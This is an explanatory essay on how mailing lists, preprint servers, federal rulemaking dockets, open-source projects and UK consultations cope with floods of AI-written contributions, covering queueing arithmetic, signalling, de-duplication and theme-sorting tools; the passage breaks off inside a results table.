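# How shared forums protect human deliberation when automated contributions flood in

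## Forums that depend on human readers

Many decisions in engineering, science and government are made in forums where a few people must read contributions from almost anyone. Engineers argue over a draft internet standard on a mailing list, researchers upload manuscripts to a preprint server, citizens and companies comment on a proposed regulation, and programmers send corrections to a free software project. Such a forum is a deliberation channel, where people read one another's arguments and reach decisions that affect others. A flood occurs when contributions, whatever their quality, arrive faster than the people responsible can read them. Generative AI has made floods more common because people still have to read each contribution, but a person can now produce a page of argument or code in seconds.

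### Who writes, who reads and what they decide

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards on which the internet runs. It has no members, and anyone may join and post to the mailing list of a working group, the team that drafts a particular standard. Other participants read what they choose, but the group's chair has to follow the argument to decide when a document can go forward. The chair makes that decision by rough consensus, judging whether the group has answered the objections rather than counting votes. Under the test in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), an objector may stay unhappy, but the group must have understood the objection and then either changed the document, explained why the problem does not matter, or knowingly accepted the problem as a worthwhile tradeoff.

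arXiv is a server where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post papers without waiting for a journal. Volunteer specialists called moderators look at each submission before it becomes public and decide whether it is scholarship of interest to the field and which category it belongs in. They leave judging the results to peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few experts to read a manuscript closely and advise whether to publish it. When AI-written review articles piled up in computer science, arXiv began to rely on outside peer review for review articles and position papers in that field, the news site The Decoder reported. Referees elsewhere now do reading that arXiv's moderators could not keep up with.

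US federal agencies make most of their regulations by notice-and-comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must consider them. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) notes that comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days and that anyone may comment on any part of the proposal. Agency staff read the docket, the rulemaking's official file, which includes all the comments, and the final rule must respond to the major criticisms. If someone challenges the rule in court, the agency must show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies agency procedures and advises agencies on them.

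The comments do change rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 and traced what happened to them. Where a comment addressed a provision that the agency later modified, the agency adopted the commenter's wording in about 11 percent of cases. For provisions the agency added, the figure was 26 percent. A language model assigned these labels, and human checkers upheld 80 percent of a sample, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. They are still high for a procedure that critics often call a formality.

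Open-source software projects have an issue tracker, a public list of bug reports and requests, and they accept pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Maintainers, many of them unpaid, review and accept these changes. A post from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kyverno and many other cloud tools, lists what a maintainer must do with every pull request: read it, understand it, judge whether it is correct and secure, consider whether the project can maintain it for years, usually ask the sender something, and find a second reader before accepting it. Security reports are more urgent, because when someone claims that an attacker could exploit a flaw, nobody knows whether users are in danger until a maintainer has checked the claim.

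### Judgment and numbers

All of these forums are supposed to judge contributions on their merits rather than count supporters. A patch that breaks the program should be rejected even if fifty people support it. The Office of the Federal Register says an agency must base a final rule on the data, arguments and facts in the record, not on how many comments favour it. Resnick makes the same point about standards with two invented cases. In the first, a hundred people declare a protocol ready and a handful object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In the second, an engineer who has lost an argument recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post in favour of the losing design. The chair asks each of them for new information, gets no reply, and may declare rough consensus despite their hundred posts.

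In practice, IETF groups were drifting towards majority voting, which is why Resnick wrote the document. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US advocacy group, calls the reminder that rulemaking is not a plebiscite a "red herring". In its view, people use that reminder to belittle mass comments (identical or near-identical comments sent through an organised campaign), which the group sees as real participation. The Center has a point, since a hundred thousand letters are some evidence that many people care. But the law requires agencies to give reasons, and more copies of the same letter add no new argument.

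Rough consensus resists crowds because the chair can easily expose them. Resnick's recruits had nothing to say when asked. Recruits with language models could each reply within a minute with three plausible paragraphs on algorithm risk, leaving the chair with a hundred replies to read. The IETF's fairness adds to the load, because on Resnick's account a substantive objection needs an answer even if it came from someone who never posts again. A forum that decides by argument can ignore a head count, but someone still has to read all hundred arguments before it can dismiss them.

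### What effort used to do

For a long time, the effort of writing limited how many contributions forums received. Contributing to open source in the mailing-list era meant subscribing, watching how the group behaved, formatting a patch correctly and explaining why it mattered. Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open-source programmes, wrote in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that this effort "didn't guarantee quality, but it filtered for engagement". It also shut people out, and projects spent years working to lower the barrier.

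The time needed to write a paper also used to limit preprint submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that arXiv's moderators used to step in only when someone submitted far more than a person could plausibly write, a threshold that lost its meaning as AI tools spread and monthly submissions doubled in two years. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the effort of writing in used to show officials what people really cared about. If writing a letter takes no effort, officials can no longer infer this from receiving one.

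### Four kinds of flood

Floods differ in what is wrong with them, and sometimes nothing is wrong with the individual contribution at all.

- Worthless text, much of it AI slop: machine-made contributions that look complete but are wrong, empty or unchecked by their sender. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received AI-generated security reports that each took hours to test, and ended their reward scheme.
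- Valid but excessive contributions. A scientist whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have a sound new paper every week.
- Duplicates from people running the same tools. Ten strangers point the same AI bug-finder at the Linux kernel and each mails its security list about the same flaw.
- Comments in other people's names, or false attribution. A California air-quality board received emails from residents who, when asked, said they had sent none.

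Forums find the second kind hardest to talk about because they cannot blame the sender. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's response because, if the server admits only as many papers as volunteers can look at, "human bandwidth" sets the size of the record instead of the amount of science done. False attribution, by contrast, does harm even in small numbers. It injures the person whose name the sender took and misleads readers who give weight to who is speaking. In science, it can take the form of adding an author without their knowledge, which arXiv's Steinn Sigurðsson told the magazine CERN Courier is "a major academic misconduct".

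The Administrative Conference of the United States made related distinctions in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. It separated mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments, and warned agencies against treating them alike. Mass comments are mainly hard to process, while the other two kinds may be deceptive. A single comment can fall into more than one category.

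The differences matter because each defence addresses a particular fault. Checking every contributor's identity stops most false attribution, but it doesn't stop a real person from sending nonsense under their own name. A cap on submissions per person restrains the overnight scientist but not the ten strangers, who have sent one report each. Software that groups similar messages would help with those ten reports but not with the scientist's papers, which are all different. Even a perfect detector of worthless text would leave the same tired readers with more valid submissions than they can handle.

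### What a defence can cost

Each defence also takes something from the forum, and five losses come up again and again.

A forum that filters contributions may miss valid ones, which is a serious loss when few people comment. In the federal dockets that Spangher and colleagues studied, the typical provision that drew any comments drew two, counting copies of a form letter as one. Wrongly discarding one of them would lose half of what the public said about that provision. Filtering by credentials is also risky, since nearly one in ten comments from private individuals had technical content.

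Newcomers have no reputation and do not know the rules, so almost any barrier affects them first, as GitHub concedes about its own new controls. They may stay out as a result. Some projects try to protect them. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a large compiler project, forbids anyone to use AI tools to fix the easy bugs it sets aside for beginners. The policy's reason is that the main value of these bugs is what people learn by fixing them.

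Contributors may have to give up anonymity or privacy, and the loss is greatest for anyone criticising an employer or a neighbour. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to hybrid public comment, told Planning Magazine that fear of data leaks discourages people from commenting. Hickler prefers small checks, such as asking for a postcode.

Extra checks take time and may slow decisions, but handling the flood of automated contributions takes time too. According to CNCF, every careless pull request makes the careful contributors behind it wait longer. At arXiv, the number of papers held for closer review has risen even faster than the number rejected.

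Discussion may also get poorer, because people who expect others to question whether they wrote their own words may say less or be more guarded. Doing nothing could also make discussion poorer, by driving people away. On a World Wide Web Consortium list in April 2026, Steve Capell warned, in a message quoted in Kyle Den Hartog's reply, that AI posts which take longer to read than to generate would lead most members to unsubscribe. A fair test of a defence therefore compares the forum that has it with what the forum would become without it, rather than with the forum as it was in 2020.

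### Helping with words and supplying the view

People use AI to write to forums in different ways. The clearest treatment of this is *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026), which Farrell and Feng wrote together after taking opposite sides on an IETF list. One had explained that AI helped to express ideas developed independently, while the other had taken the messages for machine output and stopped reading them. Each wrote some of the document's sections.

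Chong Feng, whose first language is not English, describes a routine for using an AI assistant with mailing lists. The assistant scans the lists and points out threads that look relevant. Feng reads the original messages and decides what to think, sometimes asking the assistant for the strongest counter-argument. The assistant then drafts the English, and Feng revises it, often over several rounds, to check that it says what was meant. The drafts tend to hedge where Feng does not. Feng approves and sends every message. This is assisted expression, as distinct from delegated judgment, which is asking the AI what position to take or which arguments to make and then signing the result.

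The boundary is not always clear, as Feng admits, because a good counter-argument from a machine can change a person's mind. Asking the sender a question is a practical way to tell the cases apart. Someone who formed the view can defend, amend or drop it, while a sender who delegated it has to go back to the machine and may never have read the message carefully. Kathleen Moriarty, another IETF participant, tells students that she cannot be the first person to read their assignments.

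There is now some evidence of how delegation affects the content of comments. Spangher and colleagues gave language models 558 sets of proposed federal rules, asked for comments, and compared them with those people had sent. Between 65 and 82 percent of the models' stylistic and framing devices also appeared in human comments, but only 18 to 30 percent of their claims did. One model, GPT-5 mini, opposed a proposal in 5 percent of its claims, compared with 30 percent for people, and it almost never argued from experience. An unmatched claim may be a good point that everyone missed, and the models were not the newest. They also had no human's opinion to work from, so the result bears on delegated judgment, not on Feng's way of working. Still, a docket full of such comments would give an agency the false impression that the public mostly wants small procedural changes.

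How much it matters whether a person is behind a contribution depends on the forum. A maintainer can test a patch without caring who thought of it, although someone must answer questions about it later. An account of living beside a refinery is useful to an agency only if it describes a real person's experience. The main purpose of a mailing list is discussion between people, and Stephen Farrell argues that if readers cannot tell whether a person is really taking part, the only rational response is to treat the message as spam. Those readers will also discard Feng's messages, because a message that AI helped someone express can look identical to one in which AI made the judgments.

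## Why cheap writing overwhelms reading

A small rise in contributions can bring a busy forum close to a standstill. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why.

### A forum as a queue

Suppose contributions arrive at an average rate of λ per week and the readers can finish μ per week. The ratio λ/μ is the load, or the share of the readers' time that incoming work takes up. In the simplest model, the average time from a contribution's arrival to the moment a reader finishes with it is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. For a group that can finish ten contributions a week, this gives:

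| Arrivals per week | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 weeks |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 weeks |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 2 weeks |
| 10 or more | 1 or more | no limit |

The wait grows sharply as spare capacity runs out. If a group can review ten contributions a week, going from five arrivals a week to nine adds 80 percent to the work but makes the wait five times as long. At ten, the group has no spare time to recover from a busy week. At twelve, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 after a year. Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to the human review of AI output, puts the expected wait at the backlog divided by the number finished per week, so someone who joins the queue after a year can expect to wait more than ten weeks.

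The formula rests on strong assumptions. Contributions arrive independently and at random around a steady average. Reading times also vary at random, with many short and a few long. The readers work as a single server, take contributions in order and never hurry, and no sender gives up. Real forums depart from all of these assumptions. For example, CNCF reports that the maintainers of Kyverno once found that 20 pull requests had arrived in 15 minutes.

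Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, drop the assumption about reading times. The wait before reading starts is then load/(1 − load) times the average reading time times (1 + c²)/2, where c² measures how widely reading times are spread. The simple model sets c² at 1, so with nine arrivals a week, the group above takes 0.9 weeks to reach a contribution and 0.1 weeks to read it. If c² were 4, because most messages took minutes and a few took days, the wait would be 2.25 weeks with the same average workload. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI-assisted work to have this kind of spread, since most of it passes quickly but a few hidden errors later need long repairs.

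The assumption that readers never hurry is probably the least realistic. A conference has to announce its decisions on a fixed date, so it cannot let a backlog build up and instead reduces the reading each paper gets. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had 18,800 reviewed papers for 2026 and 40,500 for 2027, and each paper got less review, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). Roughly a third of the 2027 papers exceeded what earlier growth would have predicted. Reviewers have the same amount to read whatever the cause, but it is unclear how many of these extra papers are due to AI. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people for the 2026 conference, warns that such totals do not show that automation caused the growth.

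Open-source projects have no such deadline, so their queues get longer. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that a growing number of open pull requests can delay decisions, which strains maintainers and keeps contributors waiting.

### The cost of one valid contribution

The queue model treats all contributions alike, but readers also care how many are worth reading. The confirmed rate is the share of submitted reports that turn out to be what they claim. If one report in six is valid, a maintainer reads six on average to find a valid one. The average reading time per valid report is therefore the time it takes to read one report divided by the confirmed rate.

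Suppose a report takes two hours to check. At a confirmed rate of 1 in 6, each valid report costs 12 hours. At 1 in 25 it costs 50 hours, and 48 of those go on reports that lead nowhere. (These rates are illustrative; curl's actual ones come up later, with its reward scheme.)

This arithmetic assumes that a bad report takes as long to check as a good one. If maintainers could dismiss each bad report in ten minutes, they would spend only six hours per valid report, even if just 1 in 25 were valid. Much of the damage from AI slop comes from losing those quick dismissals, because maintainers can easily recognize a clumsy false report but have to test a fluent one in the right format.

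Better AI should raise the confirmed rate, but that won't reduce the total reading time, which is the number of reports multiplied by the time each takes to read. At two hours per report, thirty reports a month take 60 hours and sixty take 120. If half the reports are valid in both months, the team spends four hours reading per valid report each time, but a team with 80 hours available can handle only the first month. Valid reports also create work after the reading, because someone has to fix the bug or answer the objection.

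Reading does not necessarily get faster either. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 code-review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026).

*Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents deployed by 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, with code and data, over twelve weeks. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour and lower on novelty and significance. In a flood of such papers, a check for errors would let most through, and somebody would still have to decide whether they mattered. In Bichler and Gopal's model, as the ratio of valid but minor papers to flawed ones rises, help with judging significance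 becomes more valuable than help with catching mistakes.

### Polish as a signal

Readers have never given every contribution equal attention. They look for clues about which ones deserve it, and careful writing was one of the most useful. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model explains how such a clue can work even when it has no value in itself. In Spence's example, an employer cannot see a worker's ability, but if able workers find a degree easier to earn, a degree can reveal ability even if the course taught them nothing useful. A signal has to be harder to send for people who lack the quality than for people who have it, so difficulty alone is not enough.

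Two programmers each think a careful review of their patch is worth ten hours of effort. One understands the project and needs four hours to write a clear explanation with sensible tests. The other does not understand it and would need fifteen. Only the first will write one, so a maintainer who sees a good explanation can infer that its sender cared and understood. Once a language model can write the explanation for either of them in ten minutes, both send one, and the maintainer can no longer infer either from it. The programmer who understood the project also loses, because a good explanation no longer sets that patch apart.

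A signal can remain informative even when AI makes it easier to produce. In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), an employer can sometimes still tell strong applicants from weak ones, but the strong applicants have to produce something more elaborate to stay ahead of their imitators. This can take more effort than the AI saves. A forum in this position would receive longer explanations and more tests, all of which its readers would have to get through.

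Vaccari also allows for evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, although employers can offer only so many of these. Employers can also rely on an applicant's record. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that as applicants with similar records differ more in their ability to manipulate application materials, the best hiring rule comes close to ignoring the materials and choosing on record alone. Because this puts newcomers at a disadvantage, Qian and Yu propose a second track on which some applicants with weaker records can still be hired based on their materials.

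### Studies of the lost signal

For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, on the biology server bioRxiv and on SSRN, which covers social science and law. They identified AI-assisted papers using differences in word frequency between abstracts written before ChatGPT and versions that a language model had rewritten. After their first AI-assisted paper, authors' output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN, relative to similar authors who had no such papers.

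The same study tested whether polish still indicated quality. It measured polish by the complexity of the writing, meaning longer sentences and words, and quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. The study does not establish cause. Its detector probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily, people chose whether to use AI, and the data end before reasoning models arrived.

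Galdin and Silbert (2025) could observe effort more directly in *Making Talk Cheap*. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts, from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records showed how long the applicant spent between opening the advertisement and applying.

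Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and employers paid attention to those proposals. On jobs with bids between $30 and $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. In the later data, from spring 2024 on, the equivalent price cut was $11 to $15, depending on which applications the estimate included. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

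Galdin and Silbert also show that employers may read only a few more applications when many more arrive. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but the number employers seem to have looked at, judging by their clicks, rose only from about 12 to 17.

Their best-known result comes from a simulation, though people often quote it as an observed effect. Using estimates from before ChatGPT, they simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Reputation would not replace the lost information, because workers' visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in estimated ability.

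A second study of Freelancer.com supports the main finding. According to Vaccari's summary, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that written applications had become less informative and that employers were turning to work histories.

Newer evidence comes from inside a forum, the journal *Organization Science*. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the abstracts of all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT's release, and papers with AI-assisted writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. Editors rejected 70 percent of papers with mostly AI text without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44 percent of papers with little or no AI text. Only 3 percent of the papers with mostly AI text were invited to revise, compared with 12 percent of those with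 little or none. Papers with light AI use did about as well as those with almost none.

So the editors could still tell weak papers from strong ones, probably without knowing which AI had written, but only by reading them. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI text and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Heavy AI use may therefore be more a sign that an author's papers would have done poorly anyway than a cause of rejection.

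Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose in human-written papers was associated with success, while the study of *Organization Science* found that more readable human-written papers did better. Both studies found that AI-assisted text was harder to read.

### From job applications to forums

The hiring results only partly apply to forums. An employer with 63 applications needs one good worker and can ignore most of the rest, whereas an agency has to consider every significant comment. The employer is also judging a person, while a maintainer is mainly judging a patch and can run it. Losing the signal therefore harms triage (deciding what to read first and how closely) more than it harms the final decision. Nearly all the Freelancer.com applicants were strangers to the employer, but many people on a standards list have argued with each other for years, so they can judge a contributor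 by more than the writing. Newcomers have no such history, so their position is closest to that of a job applicant.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. Few considered AI authorship alone a reason to reject a pull request. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it rooted in the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, even a correct patch could be hard to review. When judging newcomers, respondents gave more weight to behavior during the review than to a profile or past reputation. Reviewers under pressure may act differently from how they answered the questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which found that one-time contributors had their code accepted about 18 percent less often than expected. Their code may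 have been worse, or maintainers may have been warier of them.

### If machines also do the reading

Some people argue that the flood is an opportunity, because more contributions bring in more knowledge. If AI also helps with the reading, they say, a forum could decide better than it did when writing was hard. Some evidence supports this. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, the largest gains in output, between 43 and 89 percent, went to researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom had presumably found writing in English a burden. Researchers who adopted AI also cited newer and somewhat less-cited work. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that conferences keep submission open and put an AI review and many quick peer judgments ahead of full review. In its calculations, when every reader's judgments are twice as noisy, the new process has a hit rate of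 0.75 in picking papers, against 0.55 for the current one. No conference has yet tested those figures.

Whether automated reading relieves a queue depends on how many hours of work it leaves for people. Bartolucci and Vivo count the time people spend checking the AI's work plus the time they later spend repairing what it missed. The group from the start of this section has 20 hours a week, enough to read ten reports at two hours each, but it now receives twelve, which take 24 hours. Suppose an AI assistant cuts the checking to half an hour per report, but one assisted report in ten later needs ten hours of repairs. An assisted report then takes an hour and a half on average, and the group must send more than eight of the twelve through the assistant to get below 20 hours. If one in five needs repairs, an assisted report takes two and a half hours on average and the overload gets worse.

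Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what happens when easier writing increases the number of papers. Readers in the model have limited attention and can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it because of its author's reputation. As papers multiply, readers check a narrower middle band of authors, ignoring unknown ones and trusting famous ones without checking. AI reverses this only if it reduces the effort of checking by a larger factor than the effort of writing. If writing takes a tenth of the effort it once did, checking has to take less than a tenth before less-known authors gain readers.

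Readers could also skip the individual papers and ask an AI what most of them conclude. The case for this goes back to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of many independent judgments, each somewhat better than chance, is almost certain to be right. But AI-written papers that simply adopt the same AI's answer are not independent, because they share its mistakes. Suppose careful papers are right 80 percent of the time. When the AI is wrong, the careful papers that are right must outnumber all the wrong papers for the majority to be right. Kuhle shows that this fails once AI-written papers exceed 37.5 percent of the total. If an AI referee also rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls to about 17 percent. Real AI systems do not all make the same mistakes, but Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that were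 both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time.

The evidence on machine referees is mixed at best. In a journal founded by the agents in Bichler and Gopal's example, referees that saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also flagged 10 of the 16 corrected versions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 works, concludes that fixed tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are, because authors can query the same systems and adjust their papers until they pass.

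Automated reading is most promising where a machine can settle the question. Bichler and Gopal used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify some of the algebra in their paper. A referee therefore does not need to repeat those steps, but still has to decide whether the paper's model describes real journals.

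## Sorting, grouping and summarising what arrives

Most forums sort contributions before anyone reads them closely. US agencies do this more formally than most, and some used software for part of the work before chatbots became common. AI has made that software less effective because it can word every letter differently. But a language model could replace that software, since it can sort letters by meaning.

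### A comment's path through a docket

Suppose an agency proposes a rule requiring small sewage plants to install a new kind of flow meter, and 60,000 comments arrive. Fifty thousand are copies of a letter that an environmental group wrote in favour of the rule, some with a personal sentence added. One of the other comments comes from a plant operator in Minnesota, who warns that the meter's sensor ices over in winter and then shows no flow.

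The operator uses Regulations.gov, the government-wide comment website, which checks for automated senders. The environmental group can use a separate connection for sending comments in bulk, so the agency knows who organised them. De-duplication software then groups identical and nearly identical letters. Staff can read one letter from each group, plus anything individual senders added, and the full text of ungrouped comments. The agency may post every copy in the public docket, or just one with a note of how many people sent it.

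Staff then code the comments, tagging each one with the topics it raises, such as cost, legal authority or accuracy. The operator's comment goes to an engineer, who checks whether the sensor really freezes. Finally, the team writes the preamble, the explanation that accompanies the final rule. Drafting teams at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, must summarise the comments and specify which ones they found persuasive, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies. In the sewage case, the team can answer all 50,000 copies in one paragraph, and it also needs to write one for the operator's single comment.

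### The duty to answer

The Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind notice-and-comment, requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" and to publish a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. The stricter duty to answer significant comments comes from court decisions, including the Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), which the Administrative Conference of the United States cites. The agency may answer similar points together and need not change the rule. But if it never mentions the frozen sensor, an opponent can ask a court to strike down the rule. Treasury and IRS officials told GAO that some taxpayers have made this kind of argument against tax regulations, and that they now explain more in their preambles as a result.

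Overlooking an important letter is therefore a worse sorting error than reading the same letter twice, because it may get the rule overturned rather than just waste a few minutes of staff time.

The duty to respond applies to each issue raised, not each sender, so 50,000 copies of a letter require no more answers than one. Comment totals are also a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to write in. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) notes that, in the department's own consultations, the share of responses that mention a theme is not the share of the public that holds the view, and a common theme does not necessarily matter more to the decision.

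Free Press, which campaigns on media policy, shares the Center for Progressive Reform's worry that this reasoning belittles campaigns. In 2021 it objected that a draft of the Administrative Conference's recommendations on mass comments might "denigrate" them as a disruption. The final text takes no position on how much the number of comments should count. The Center takes the more than 4 million comments on a 2014 power-plant rule and the more than 20 million on net neutrality in 2017 as signs that people are eager to participate. The net neutrality docket is a weak example, though, because New York's attorney general had exposed an industry-funded effort to fill it with millions of paid-for comments, as Free Press itself pointed out.

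### When every letter has different words

Software finds exact copies by comparing texts character by character. To find near-copies, it commonly splits each letter into overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two letters share. For example, a letter that reads "I support this rule because it will keep sewage out of rivers" has twelve words and so ten runs of three. If a second sender changes "rivers" to "lakes", nine runs stay the same and each letter has one of its own. The two letters share 9 of 11 distinct runs, or 82 percent, and the software groups them.

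Suppose a third supporter asks a chatbot for help and sends "Please adopt the proposal, since accurate monitoring will mean cleaner waterways". This letter makes much the same point as the first but shares no run of three words with it, so the software scores their similarity at zero and passes the third letter to staff as a new comment.

The older method could save a lot of work. In November 2024 Richard Revesz, who then headed the White House office that reviews regulations, said one agency had used a de-duplication tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Reading those would still take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. If every sender had used a chatbot, the tool might have removed very little.

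The IRS has dealt with both kinds of campaign. A 2023 proposal on a tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989 posted comments. Interest groups had given their members templates, and software can match comments based on the same template. Another proposal that year, on digital assets such as cryptocurrency, drew 44,821. Some of those commenters reported using AI, and IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. Other commenters complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their concerns.

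The officials said they had enough staff at the time to handle both floods of comments, and that the volume did not substantially change their schedule. De-duplication software found some duplicates among the digital-asset comments and helped sort the comments by how closely they addressed the proposal. The IRS has used the software for only about five proposed rules, partly because uploading comments and setting up accounts can take longer than sorting by hand.

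An agency could instead group letters by meaning. A language model can turn each letter into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that letters about similar things get similar lists. The chatbot's sentence would then be grouped with the original. But the Minnesota operator's comment might join the same group if it began by supporting accurate monitoring before it mentioned the ice, and staff who read one sample letter from that group would never see the problem. A stricter threshold for similarity would separate the operator's letter but leave more reworded copies for staff to read. Searching within each group is therefore important. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies to choose software that helps staff find the unique content of comments, like the search tools in commercial legal databases.

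### Federal proposals

The Conference makes separate, non-binding recommendations for each of the three kinds of troublesome comment. For mass comments, it wants the General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, to give agencies a common de-duplication tool. Agencies may invite an organiser to send one letter with many signatures, or they may post only one copy of identical letters. If they post one copy, they should still count the rest in the reported total, explain what they did, and let people check that their own comment arrived.

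When an agency identifies a comment as computer-generated, the Conference advises it to flag the comment or store it separately. If the agency relies on such a comment in the final rule, it should disclose that. People whose names someone else has used should be able to ask the agency to remove the comment or just their name, even after the deadline. If the agency relies on a falsely attributed comment, it should keep an anonymous version in the docket. The argument may still be sound despite the false name, and readers of the rule need to see what persuaded the agency.

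Revesz reported some progress on this agenda in 2024. Agencies had new tools for grouping comments, Regulations.gov was due to get further checks on senders, and dozens of regulatory staff from many agencies were meeting regularly to exchange advice. This work followed an executive order from President Biden, which the next administration revoked in January 2025.

GAO found that as of 2026 the IRS had no policy on mass comments or comments written with AI, and no way to recognise the latter, a difficult problem that the next section covers. GAO recommended that the IRS set procedures for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including AI-assisted ones. Treasury refused, saying that its guidelines reflect long experience with mass comments and are intentionally non-prescriptive. GAO replied that the IRS handbook contains no specific guidance on the subject. Treasury's flexibility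 has worked so far, but it leaves each drafting team to decide, while comments are pouring in, whether to use the software and what to do with near-copies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would make some of these practices compulsory. Representative Higgins of Louisiana introduced the bill, H.R. 9643, and it was still only a proposal when it came before a House committee meeting on 22 July 2026. Under its terms, agencies would have to:

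- verify, as far as possible, that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
- label mass comments where they can reasonably identify them;
- give the number of matching submissions whenever they post a single copy;
- adopt a policy within a year on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments.

The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and GAO would have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them. The bill states that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments.

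The human check tests only whether a person sends the comment, so someone who pastes in a chatbot's letter passes. The broader labelling rule covers "substantively identical" comments from an organised campaign. These could include letters that AI has reworded, but staff would first have to recognise them as the same. If an agency then posted only one version, it would hide any details found only in the others, and outsiders would find it harder to notice if staff had grouped the wrong letters together.

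### Sorting by theme

The UK government has gone further and uses language models to sort responses to its public consultations. It runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government team that builds software for departments, made a tool called Consult that goes through all the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials merge, split, add or delete themes until they are satisfied. A language model then labels each response with the themes it mentions, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

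CAT, which the Department for Transport built with the Alan Turing Institute, follows a similar routine. It runs the model over the responses several times, in different orders, to collect more themes. It assigns labels by majority vote among models and keeps a separate list of rare but potentially important points, called golden insights.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult, the Incubator's tool, on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six experts divided the responses among themselves and corrected any of Consult's labels they disagreed with. They left the labels unchanged on 60 percent of responses.

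The main score in these tests is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the person accepts, and recall is the share of the person's labels that the tool found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a person labels a letter "cost" and "safety" and the tool labels it only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators average F1 over all responses, and an average of 1 means perfect agreement.

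In a second, much larger test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator also tested responses that people had sent through an outside campaign's website.

| Source | Material | Reviewers saw the tool's labels | Tool and person (F1) | Two people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makinson and colleagues | Cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier test |
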